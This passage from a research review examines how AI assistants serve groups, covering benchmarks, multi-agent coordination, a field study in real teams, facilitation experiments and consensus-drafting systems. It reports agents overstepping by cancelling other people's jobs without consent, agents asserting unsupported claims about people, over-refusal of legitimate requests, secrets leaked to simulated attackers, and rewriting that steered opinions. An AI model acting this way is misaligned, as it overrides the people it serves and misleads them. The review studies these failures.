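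- **Meetings.** The model has to collect people's availability and find a time that suits everyone who must attend.

Yang and colleagues tested 26 models. Another language model simulated the users in the access and meeting scenarios. The table shows four of the strongest models. GLM-5.3 is a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download.

| Model | Chose the right requests (F1) | Carried them out | Kept information private | Served authorised users | Scheduled the meeting |
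|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |

GPT-5.6 Sol almost never revealed a secret, but it also failed to help many people who were entitled to an answer. Claude Sonnet 5 was more helpful but revealed more secrets. Its privacy score fell from 99.7 out of 100 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth, so a short test would have made it look much safer than it was. Even GLM-5.3 failed in one of every five attempts to arrange a meeting. Its success rate was 85.2% when people stated all their constraints at the start and 75.0% when it had to ask for some of them.

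Assistants also tended to carry out requests less well when users' requests conflicted. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94.2 when the requests were compatible and 86.8 when they clashed, though the conflict may not explain the whole gap. Yang and colleagues gave four older models the same requests with the other users removed. On requests from the conflict scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 73.6 with the whole group present and only 66.5 with the top-ranking person alone. On requests from the compatible scenarios, it scored 87.3 when working for one person at a time, which suggests that the conflict scenarios contained harder requests. The weakest of the four models, however, did improve on the conflict scenarios when the lower-ranking people were removed.

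The evidence from scheduling meetings is clearer. When assistants dealt with one organiser who answered from everybody's calendars, instead of each person separately, success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points, although the constraints were the same. GPT-5.2 went from 63.0% to 94.4%, so it could evidently solve the scheduling problem, and most of its failures came from having to deal with separate people. The absolute rates also depend on which model plays the users, and success fell by 3 to 28 points when a weaker one did.

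GPT-5.2 seems to have become more cautious with everyone when several people were present. When it talked to one person at a time, it served 99.5% of authorised users but gave secrets away to about a third of the attackers. In a group, it revealed no secrets but served only 60.3% of authorised users.

Another test gave the highest authority to people with junior job titles and told the models that authority belonged to whoever owned the task. Three of the four models handled this well. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell by 6.7 points, so it was partly relying on titles. A shared assistant with the same habit might side with someone more senior about a budget that the team had entrusted to an intern.

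Yang and colleagues stress that Muses-Bench tests whether models comply with explicit rules, not whether they can aggregate preferences in general. A model with a perfect score might still have no sensible way to choose among plans P, Q and R for Ana, Ben and Chloe, who have equal rank and no secrets.

### One agent for everyone, or one each

*Worse Together* compares two ways of serving a group. In one, a single coordinator agent receives everyone's requests. In the other, each person has their own agent, and the agents can message each other. Paliskara and colleagues ran both in 77 simulated scenarios across four environments in which people share a limited resource.

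| What people share | Measure of success | Model | One coordinator | An agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of the best possible value | Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| | | Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for software changes | Share of the best possible value | Claude Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| | | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar, with facts arriving over several calls | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | Claude Opus 5 | 84.6% | 70.2% |
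| | | Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.6% | 44.8% |

In the last environment, which involved group meals and trips, the coordinator honoured a particular person's request about twice as often as the separate agents did. The reasons for the gap differed, and so did the fixes that worked.

**Nobody set priorities.** In the budget environment, 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight allowance of tokens, the units in which AI companies measure text. In one scenario, four people have 92 jobs that need 288 million tokens, but the allowance is 100 million. The researchers explain their deadlines and what is at stake, and the agents have to work out which jobs matter most. Many agents did nothing. As teams grew from four to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Larger teams also spent tokens on work they never finished, which earned nothing.

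Paliskara and colleagues found that adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own helped. When they told the lead to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator, even if the lead could only give advice. Teams of sixteen improved but still did worse than the coordinator.

The queue for software changes had a similar problem. Four programmers each wanted a fix in the next release, but there was not enough testing capacity for all of them. The separate agents put pairs of fixes in the right order of value 19 to 49% of the time, compared with 97 to 100% for the coordinator. Teams reached 97% of the best possible value with a lead, a shared list of priorities and an early decision to drop the last fix on the list. Claude Opus 5 agents did about as well with the list alone.

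Both environments score a group by the sum rule, adding up values that the researchers assigned to each job. This can reward agents for treating an individual badly. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Claude Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times and Claude Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. If Ben's agent cancels Chloe's job without asking her, to make room for a more valuable one, the group's score improves, but she may reasonably object.

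**Agents often had the facts they needed but didn't act on them.** In the clinic, every appointment is taken, so making room for an urgent patient means moving a routine one. Each caller has their own agent. When patients gave all the facts in one call, three of the five models did nearly as well with separate agents as with a coordinator. When the facts arrived over several calls, all five did worse. Poor communication explains only part of this. When Claude Opus 5's agents failed a patient in that condition, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end 80% of the time. The agents often booked a later day to avoid moving anyone. Claude Opus 5 did better when its agents could not message each other (81.0%) than when they could (69.5%), although they could still read shared patient notes.

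Firmer instructions fixed most of this. Paliskara and colleagues told the agents to book urgent patients that day, to use information from other callers, such as relatives, and to finish the booking before the call ended. Success across all the clinic scenarios rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Claude Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Claude Sonnet 5. Both rates are higher than either model's coordinator achieved, but the coordinators did not have the new instructions.

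**Messages often arrived too late.** In the group orders, one person makes a request that affects the others, such as an early dinner because of a medication schedule. The other agents nearly always sent this request to the agent placing the order, but it reached that agent's context (the text the model was working from) in only 47 to 67% of runs before the order went through.

The researchers repeated runs that had failed, with different changes:

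| Change | Claude Opus 5 kept the request | Claude Sonnet 5 kept the request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead can place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| No order until the agent has read its messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |

Many failed runs succeeded when rerun unchanged, so blocking early orders improved the result by about 28 points for Claude Opus 5 and 32 for Claude Sonnet 5. Having a lead made no real difference, since a lead with unread messages can make the same mistake.

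More than half of the Claude runs also included a claim about a person that the agent had no evidence for. Claude Opus 5 identified these claims in its own runs and Claude Sonnet 5's, and the researchers didn't check its judgements against people's. They also couldn't tell whether the claims caused any failures. Still, if Ana's agent tells the others without evidence that Chloe doesn't mind eating late, the group may act on a preference she doesn't have.

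These experiments suggest that a single coordinator is better for most shared work, at least until agents have clear priorities and reliable messages. Anthropic has similarly observed that agents work well together when they can treat one another as tools, but struggle with peers that have their own goals and no clear hierarchy. However, a coordinator learns everyone's secrets, a drawback that *Worse Together* didn't measure. The Muses-Bench results give little reason to trust current models to keep those secrets through a long conversation.

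### Five months in real teams

Simulated users have no history with each other and no colleagues to embarrass. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI agent that joined the chats and documents of more than 20 teams in a large technology company. Over five months, the agent filed bugs, scheduled meetings and summarised discussions, often on its own initiative. The researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams. All the authors work at Google and some built the agent, but the developers saw only the findings and anonymised quotations.

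The agent often had permission to do things that its colleagues would have known not to do. One person kept an unfinished poster in the team's folder. When a colleague asked how it was going, the poster's owner said it was looking good, and the agent posted the link for everyone. The agent was allowed to open the file, so a test of access rules would not have caught the mistake. It also tagged a vice president in 16 engineering bugs, treated old notes as current policy, and turned passing ideas into documents that nobody wanted.

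One agent's developers tried to protect people's confidences by preventing it from using private conversations in group chats. One participant found this too strict. A good project manager uses what people say in private to guide a group without repeating it. If Deniz tells the assistant privately that he doubts the figures, he may want it to suggest a check without naming him. Complete separation prevents this, but an assistant that can use what he said could give him away even if it tries to be discreet.

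Nobody had settled who was in charge of the agent either. One person compared it to an intern taking orders from nine people, and said that if they told it to respond less often, it would agree, but they had no idea where in its memory it had recorded the request.

People also disagreed about how the agent should behave. One team gave it a name and thought its friendly manner showed an understanding of the team, while people elsewhere disliked its emojis and praise. Teams could adjust its personality, but everyone in a channel had to share the same one. If Ana wants a cheerful assistant and Ben wants a silent one, they have to decide together, just as they would when choosing a project plan.

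The agent's presence changed what people said. It sometimes sent private messages about people's tone, and one participant felt they had to be positive all the time to avoid a complaint. Others moved sensitive discussions to chats that the agent could not read. An assistant that infers preferences from the remaining messages would therefore overestimate how cheerful and united the team is. None of the simulations included this effect, because their users had no reason to hide from the assistant.

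The agent also interfered with how colleagues helped each other. When someone asked for help in a group chat, the agent sometimes responded first. Colleagues then assumed somebody was dealing with the problem and stayed silent, even if the agent's reply was useless.

The agent did help some people. It found a design document that had been lost in a chat for a month, and the author's technical lead then approved the document. In a channel with 1,500 members, it politely moved two people who were dominating the conversation into a side thread. But several participants would have preferred an agent that started with small tasks and gained more freedom as it proved reliable, as a new employee does.

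The interviews can't show how common any of this was. Qadri and colleagues chose people with contrasting opinions, 11 of the 17 were software engineers, and four had used the agent for only a week. Their agent was also designed to be unusually forward.

Short trials can mislead in another way, because teams' opinions of an assistant change. *Out of sync* (2026) followed 17 student teams through five weekly sessions with an AI teammate. Teams with a "supportive" version at first rated their collaboration lower than teams with a "cognitive" version did, but rated it higher by the end. Each group had only eight or nine teams, but a study that stopped after one session would have ranked the two versions in the opposite order.

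### Enforcing rules outside the model

A model that sometimes forgets who may see the salary database doesn't have to guard it alone. Fan, Nie and Dai (2026), in *Harness-MU*, put ordinary software around the model to enforce a team's rules:

1. Before the model writes anything, a gatekeeper looks up each person's rank and what they may see.
2. A mediator works out which requests take precedence and prepares instructions for the reply to each person.
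3. A separate copy of the model writes each reply. It sees shared information and that person's messages, but not anyone else's private conversation.
4. A checker scans each reply and replaces it with a refusal if it contains something the reader may not see.

Fan and colleagues tested this with four models on the instruction and access scenarios from Muses-Bench. No model revealed any listed secret. DeepSeek served authorised users 98.9% of the time, up from 59.7%, and a GPT model did so 58.9% of the time, up from 25.7%. When instructions conflicted, accuracy rose from 87.0% to 97.4% for DeepSeek and from 30.9% to 78.1% for the GPT model.

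The perfect privacy score was almost guaranteed, because the checker searches for the same list of words and numbers that the benchmark uses to detect a leak. If the list contains a salary of "84,000", the checker and the benchmark would both miss a reply that puts it at "just under eighty-five thousand". Without the checker, DeepSeek scored 93.2% on privacy, almost the same as the 92.6% it scored without Harness-MU at all.

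The improvement in helpfulness is better evidence. It came mainly from giving each person a separate copy of the model, so that an attacker's messages no longer led the model to treat everyone else as suspicious. Yang and colleagues' tests are consistent with this, since all four models served authorised users better when nobody else was in the conversation. The gains in following instructions also came mostly from the new structure. On compatible requests, the GPT model's score rose from 42.2% to 83.2% before any corrections from the checker, and to 91.2% after them.

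A company that already knows its rules should probably enforce them this way. But Harness-MU can't supply rules that nobody has written down, and the person with the unfinished poster had never marked it as secret. Its mediator tries to satisfy lower-ranking people where their wishes are compatible with their superiors', but it takes everyone's wishes as stated and doesn't look for the reasons behind them. If Ruth outranks Deniz, the mediator could enforce her two-page limit and drop his methods section without asking her whether the methods could go in an appendix. Fan and colleagues also left out the meeting scenario, in which separate replies aren't enough because everyone has to be given the same time.

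### Loyalty to one person

When each person has their own agent, that agent has to represent them to others, and it can give in too easily. In an earlier simulation by Microsoft, agents in a marketplace accepted the first proposal they received up to 93% of the time.

*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tested 13 models as representatives of one principal. In one case, an agent is selling a car for someone who is asking $15,000 but would accept $12,000, which she doesn't want the buyer to know. The agent fails if it reveals the minimum, hints that the seller is in a hurry or gives way under pressure. It also fails if it refuses a reasonable request from the seller, such as summarising her own notes. Li works at Pine AI, a company that sells agents of this kind.

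Nine of the models failed in fewer than 20% of cases. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3.5-27B failed in 54 to 75%, almost always by refusing too much. Li and Shi then wrote a set of loyalty rules, including one to treat the other party as a stranger whose claims the agent can't verify. These rules cut one model's failures from 25% to 12%, but raised GPT-5 mini's from 44% to 76%. They also made some agents mistake their own principal for the stranger and refuse its requests. In a separate test of 12 such cases, labeling each message with who the agent was talking to reduced these refusals from nine to three.

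Li and Shi also tried several ways of training small models to be more loyal, but none made both leaks and refusals rare. They conclude that the trade-off is structural. That is a strong conclusion to draw from small models and a few training methods, especially since Harness-MU improved both privacy and helpfulness in a setting where software could look up the secrets.

For a team, the labels are more useful than the loyalty rules. A shared assistant also needs to know reliably whether a message comes from Ruth or Deniz. But if colleagues' agents bargained like strangers, they would hide the facts that make a compromise possible. Chloe's agent should tell the others that she needs written descriptions of the charts, so that they can take this into account. She may still want it to keep her medical history private, so she has to be able to tell it which facts it can share.

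## Can an AI help a team agree?

Every rule for combining preferences takes those preferences as given. When Ana, Ben and Chloe rated plans P, Q and R, five rules produced three different winners. Suppose Ben rates R at only 2 because he expects it to take up his weekends, but Chloe knows the client has postponed the deadline by a month. If she tells him, his rating of R might rise to 8. All five rules would then pick R, and the team would no longer have to choose between the rules.

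An assistant can help by acting as a facilitator, who guides a group's discussion without making its decision. It might ask Ben why he dislikes R and ask whether anyone knows more about the deadline. This should help most when people disagree because they know different things. If Ben already knows about the deadline and dislikes R because the work bores him, Chloe's news won't change his mind and they will have to negotiate. Many disagreements probably come from differences in both knowledge and preferences, and a team may not know what is causing theirs until people explain their reasons.

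### Facts that only one person has

Psychologists study how groups use unshared facts with the "hidden profile" task, in which a group can find the best option only by combining what its members know. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), groups of three chose between candidates for a university post. Everyone knew that the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. But each person saw only six of each candidate's ten ratings, four that everyone saw and two that nobody else did.

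| Exceptional ratings visible to | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| First member | **3** | 1 | 2 |
| Second member | 1 | **3** | 2 |
| Third member | 2 | 1 | **3** |
| The group, if it shares everything | **4** | 3 | 3 |

A formula can't solve this problem. If the members scored each candidate by the exceptional ratings they could see, adding up their scores would give 7 points to C, 6 to A and 5 to B. C would win because the sum triple-counts the ratings that everyone saw.

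The experiment had 138 groups of strangers, who talked by text for at least five minutes. Some had no facilitator. In the others, GPT-5 wrote messages either to the whole group or privately to each member. It worked as follows:

1. When someone posted a message, the model scored three possible responses from 0 to 100 for how much they would help: summarising the discussion, prompting a quiet member, or arguing against an emerging agreement.
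2. If the highest score was above 70, the model wrote that response.
3. If anyone had posted in the meantime, the program discarded the response and started again.

The facilitator didn't know the candidates' ratings.

| | No facilitator | Private messages | Messages to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that chose A unanimously | 15 of 46 (32.6%) | 26 of 46 (56.5%) | 26 of 46 (56.5%) |
| Privately held ratings of A that members shared, out of 6 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
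| Groups in which every member had seen enough to put A first | 15 | 12 | 19 |

This is a large improvement, but better sharing of facts explains only part of it. With private messages, fewer groups had all the facts they needed than without a facilitator, yet more groups chose A. In 11 of the facilitated groups, no member had seen enough facts to rank A first, but six of those groups still chose A unanimously.

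Facilitation may have worked partly by making people readier to agree. It more than quadrupled the odds of a unanimous vote for any candidate, and only unanimous votes for A counted as correct. The facilitator's instructions also included the topics on which each member held private ratings, information that a real assistant might lack. A shared assistant might know that Deniz handles the figures but often won't know who has the missing fact.

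Participants rated the facilitator more highly when it wrote to the whole group. Some who received private messages disliked that their teammates were getting different ones.

### More facts, but no better decisions

An earlier experiment by Microsoft researchers had a less encouraging result. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) asked 281 groups of five to choose a city for a sporting event. The best city scored 6 and the runner-up 2, counting advantages minus disadvantages. But each member's own facts made the runner-up look best, so everyone started out favouring it.

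Each group had no facilitator, a single message encouraging members to share information, a human facilitator, or GPT-4o as facilitator. Groups with GPT-4o mentioned 2.9 more facts on average than groups with no facilitator, and every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of them, compared with 39%. However, 23% of the groups with GPT-4o chose the best city, compared with 31% with no facilitator and 30% with a human one. These differences weren't statistically significant.

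Many groups had the facts they needed and didn't use them. If the groups had counted the advantages and disadvantages they mentioned, 63% of those with GPT-4o and 60% of those without a facilitator would have picked the best city. The final choice was more strongly associated with facts about the runner-up than with facts about the best city, which suggests that people held on to their first impressions.

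Chance alone is unlikely to explain why the two experiments disagree. A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of GPT-4o runs from a loss of 23 percentage points to a gain of 6, while the gain in the hiring task was 24 points. But the experiments differed in many ways:

| | Hiring task | City task |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5 | GPT-4o |
| Group size | 3 | 5 |
| Members' first choices | All different, and one was right | All the same, and wrong |
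| Timing of messages | When the model judged that one would help | Every 90 seconds, and when someone addressed it |
| Argued against early agreement | Yes | No |
| How members judged the options | By a rule they all knew | By weighing the facts themselves |
| Pay | Bonus if everyone chose correctly | Flat fee |

Neither experiment varied any of these features, so these explanations are conjecture. The first choices seem the most likely reason. When three people each favour a different candidate, they have to give reasons, but five people who already agree may see little point in discussing the alternatives. A facilitator that argued for another city might have helped. Timing may matter too, since some participants in the city task found the regular messages repetitive or felt rushed. The bonus can't explain the improvement by itself, because groups without a facilitator could also earn it.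 It may, however, have made people more willing to respond to a facilitator.

People with less power find it harder to argue against a majority, and an AI system could do it for them. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) tested two ways to do this with 96 participants. When the AI system wrote counterarguments, satisfaction improved and discussions became more balanced. When it instead passed on messages from people in the minority, those people took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied.

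### When there is no right answer

A team dividing money between good causes can have all the same facts and still disagree. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a real donation of $7,200. Groups of three discussed how to split a budget between three charities, and each person then chose a final split. They did this three times with different charities. Groups that agreed more closely had more influence over where the money went.

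One experiment, with 204 people, compared three models as facilitators. The main one, with 675 people, compared two styles of facilitation by Gemini 2.5 Flash with no facilitator:

| Facilitator | Agreement before discussion (0–100) | Agreement after | "I felt heard" (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.8 | 80.7 | 4.5 |
| Summarised people's views | 50.4 | 82.2 | 4.4 |
| Stepped in when it detected a problem, such as a silent member | 51.1 | 77.5 | 4.4 |

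Neither style significantly changed how much agreement rose. There was little room for improvement, because more than half of the discussions without a facilitator ended in complete agreement. Participants still preferred having a facilitator, and often said it made the discussion more inclusive. Neither their ratings after each round nor the transcripts support this. In the transcripts, people's shares of the conversation were about as unequal as before.

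The facilitators did affect where the money went. Compared with groups that had no facilitator, people gave the Global Fund for Women an average of 5.5 percentage points less when the facilitator stepped in to fix problems and 3.8 points less when it summarised. Both facilitators had instructions not to introduce ideas of their own. After reading transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suggest that facilitators often repeated a split somebody had proposed, which gave an unusual proposal more weight, but they didn't test this explanation. The analysis of individual charities was exploratory, although shifts this statistically clear would be unlikely to arise by chance even across nine charities and two facilitators.

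The 5.5-point shift is only $55 on a budget of $1,000, but no single group could have noticed it, because it shows up only in the average over many groups. It didn't show up in the agreement scores either, and there was no correct answer to check the decisions against. If many teams use the same assistant, it could push all of their decisions in the same direction, whereas the leanings of different human facilitators might partly cancel out.

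The shift might be harmless if the facilitators got people to think harder about a charity. But if people shifted because whichever number came up first was repeated, they had no good reason to change their decisions. A team could guard against this by having everyone write down a split privately before the discussion and telling the assistant to mention all of these proposals or none.

### Writing a statement for the group

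An assistant can also look for agreement by drafting a text that everyone might accept. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, built an early system for this at DeepMind:

1. Four or five people each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower speed limits.
2. A language model reads the opinions and writes 16 possible group statements.
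3. A reward model estimates how strongly each person would agree with each statement, based on the opinion that person wrote.
4. The program combines the estimates and picks the statement with the highest group score.

The group score comes from a formula that covers several familiar rules, where u is a person's estimated agreement and α is a number the designer chooses:

Group score = [ average of u^(1 − α) ]^(1 / (1 − α))

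When α = 0, this is the average. It ranks statements as the product rule does when α approaches 1, and as maximin does when α grows very large. In the experiments, which rule was used made no reliable difference to how much people agreed. Among the strongest dissenters, statements picked by the average already did better than those from simpler systems.

People rated their favourite AI-written statement above their favourite opinion from other members of their group 65% of the time. The statements also depended on who had contributed. When the researchers secretly left out someone's opinion, that person agreed with the statement about half a point less on a seven-point scale.

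The system's successor is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, kept the first three steps but replaced the group score with a simulated election. The program uses its estimates to predict how each person would rank the statements. It then applies a voting rule called the Schulze method, which picks any statement that would beat every other in a two-way vote and has a procedure for resolving cycles. Under this rule, nearly identical statements can't split the vote. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain that rankings avoid comparing how strongly different people feel.

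People then rank the leading statements themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The system uses these to write new statements, and the group votes again.

The 2024 experiments involved more than 5,000 people in the UK and used a language model from 2022, so they are now mainly of historical interest. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators were participants with some training and a bonus for success, not professionals. In one set of groups, the share whose members all took the same side rose from 22.8% before the process to 38.6% after it. Agreement didn't rise in groups whose members only read each other's opinions. People's views seemed to converge similarly when a human mediator's statement won, so the process may matter more than who writes the statement.

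Criticism helped people in the minority. They made up 29% of a divided group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% after the criticisms. People's own views still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. Systems that summarise much larger groups may treat minorities less well. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), every model tested represented minority opinions less well than other opinions when it summarised 1,000 contributions.

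The DeepMind researchers replicated their main results with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. They also found no sign that slanted statements had caused the changes in people's views. But slanted wording is a risk in general. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) found that models asked to improve people's posts changed the opinions in them, even when told to preserve the meaning. Those opinions tended to shift towards the views the models themselves expressed.

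Other critics object to the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas himself didn't think deliberation should be organised around consensus. It also reports Palomo Hernández's point that the training data, the target and the voting rule all reflect a view of what deliberation is for. A designer who aims for the widest endorsement has decided that a statement most people can accept is better than a clear account of why they disagree.

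Generative social choice is an alternative that keeps some of the disagreement. *Habermolt* (2026) credits Fish and colleagues with methods for choosing a set of statements that represents people's freely written opinions in proportion to how many people hold them. If a third of a department holds a distinct view, for example, one of three statements should reflect it. These methods would be less useful to Ana, Ben and Chloe, because three statements for three people could just be their own opinions, and they would still have to choose a plan.

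### What agreement leaves out

People can agree to a statement without getting what they need. Ruth, Deniz and Paul could all endorse "We should send accurate reports promptly" and still disagree about whether to send an unchecked report on Thursday. The easiest way to write something that everyone accepts is to leave out the decision that divides them. An assistant that looks for agreement should therefore ask people to agree on a specific action and on what happens if the figures aren't ready.

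Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that people may endorse a statement because the process seemed fair, even if it doesn't fully match their views. Their participants reported that their views didn't change in about 60% of rounds and moved towards the group's position in 30%. Yet in two thirds of rounds, they chose the group's statement over their own original opinion as the best expression of their current view. This is some evidence that the statements captured what people thought, but people may also prefer a polished statement to a paragraph they wrote in five minutes.

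Agreement is weaker evidence when people are under pressure to agree. Groups in both the hiring and charity experiments had an incentive to agree. Colleagues have other reasons, such as wanting to finish a meeting or keep a manager happy. Bakker and colleagues also warn that somebody could present a consensus statement as unanimous and use it to justify an action the minority opposes.

An assistant can learn more by privately asking each person to rate the plans before and after the discussion, and to say what changed. If Ben's rating of R rises from 2 to 8 and he mentions the new deadline, his agreement is good evidence that R now suits him. If he still rates R 2 but votes for it, he may be making a reasonable concession to his colleagues. The assistant can help the team go ahead with R, but it shouldn't record R as Ben's preference. It could also remind the team of his concession the next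 time their preferences conflict.
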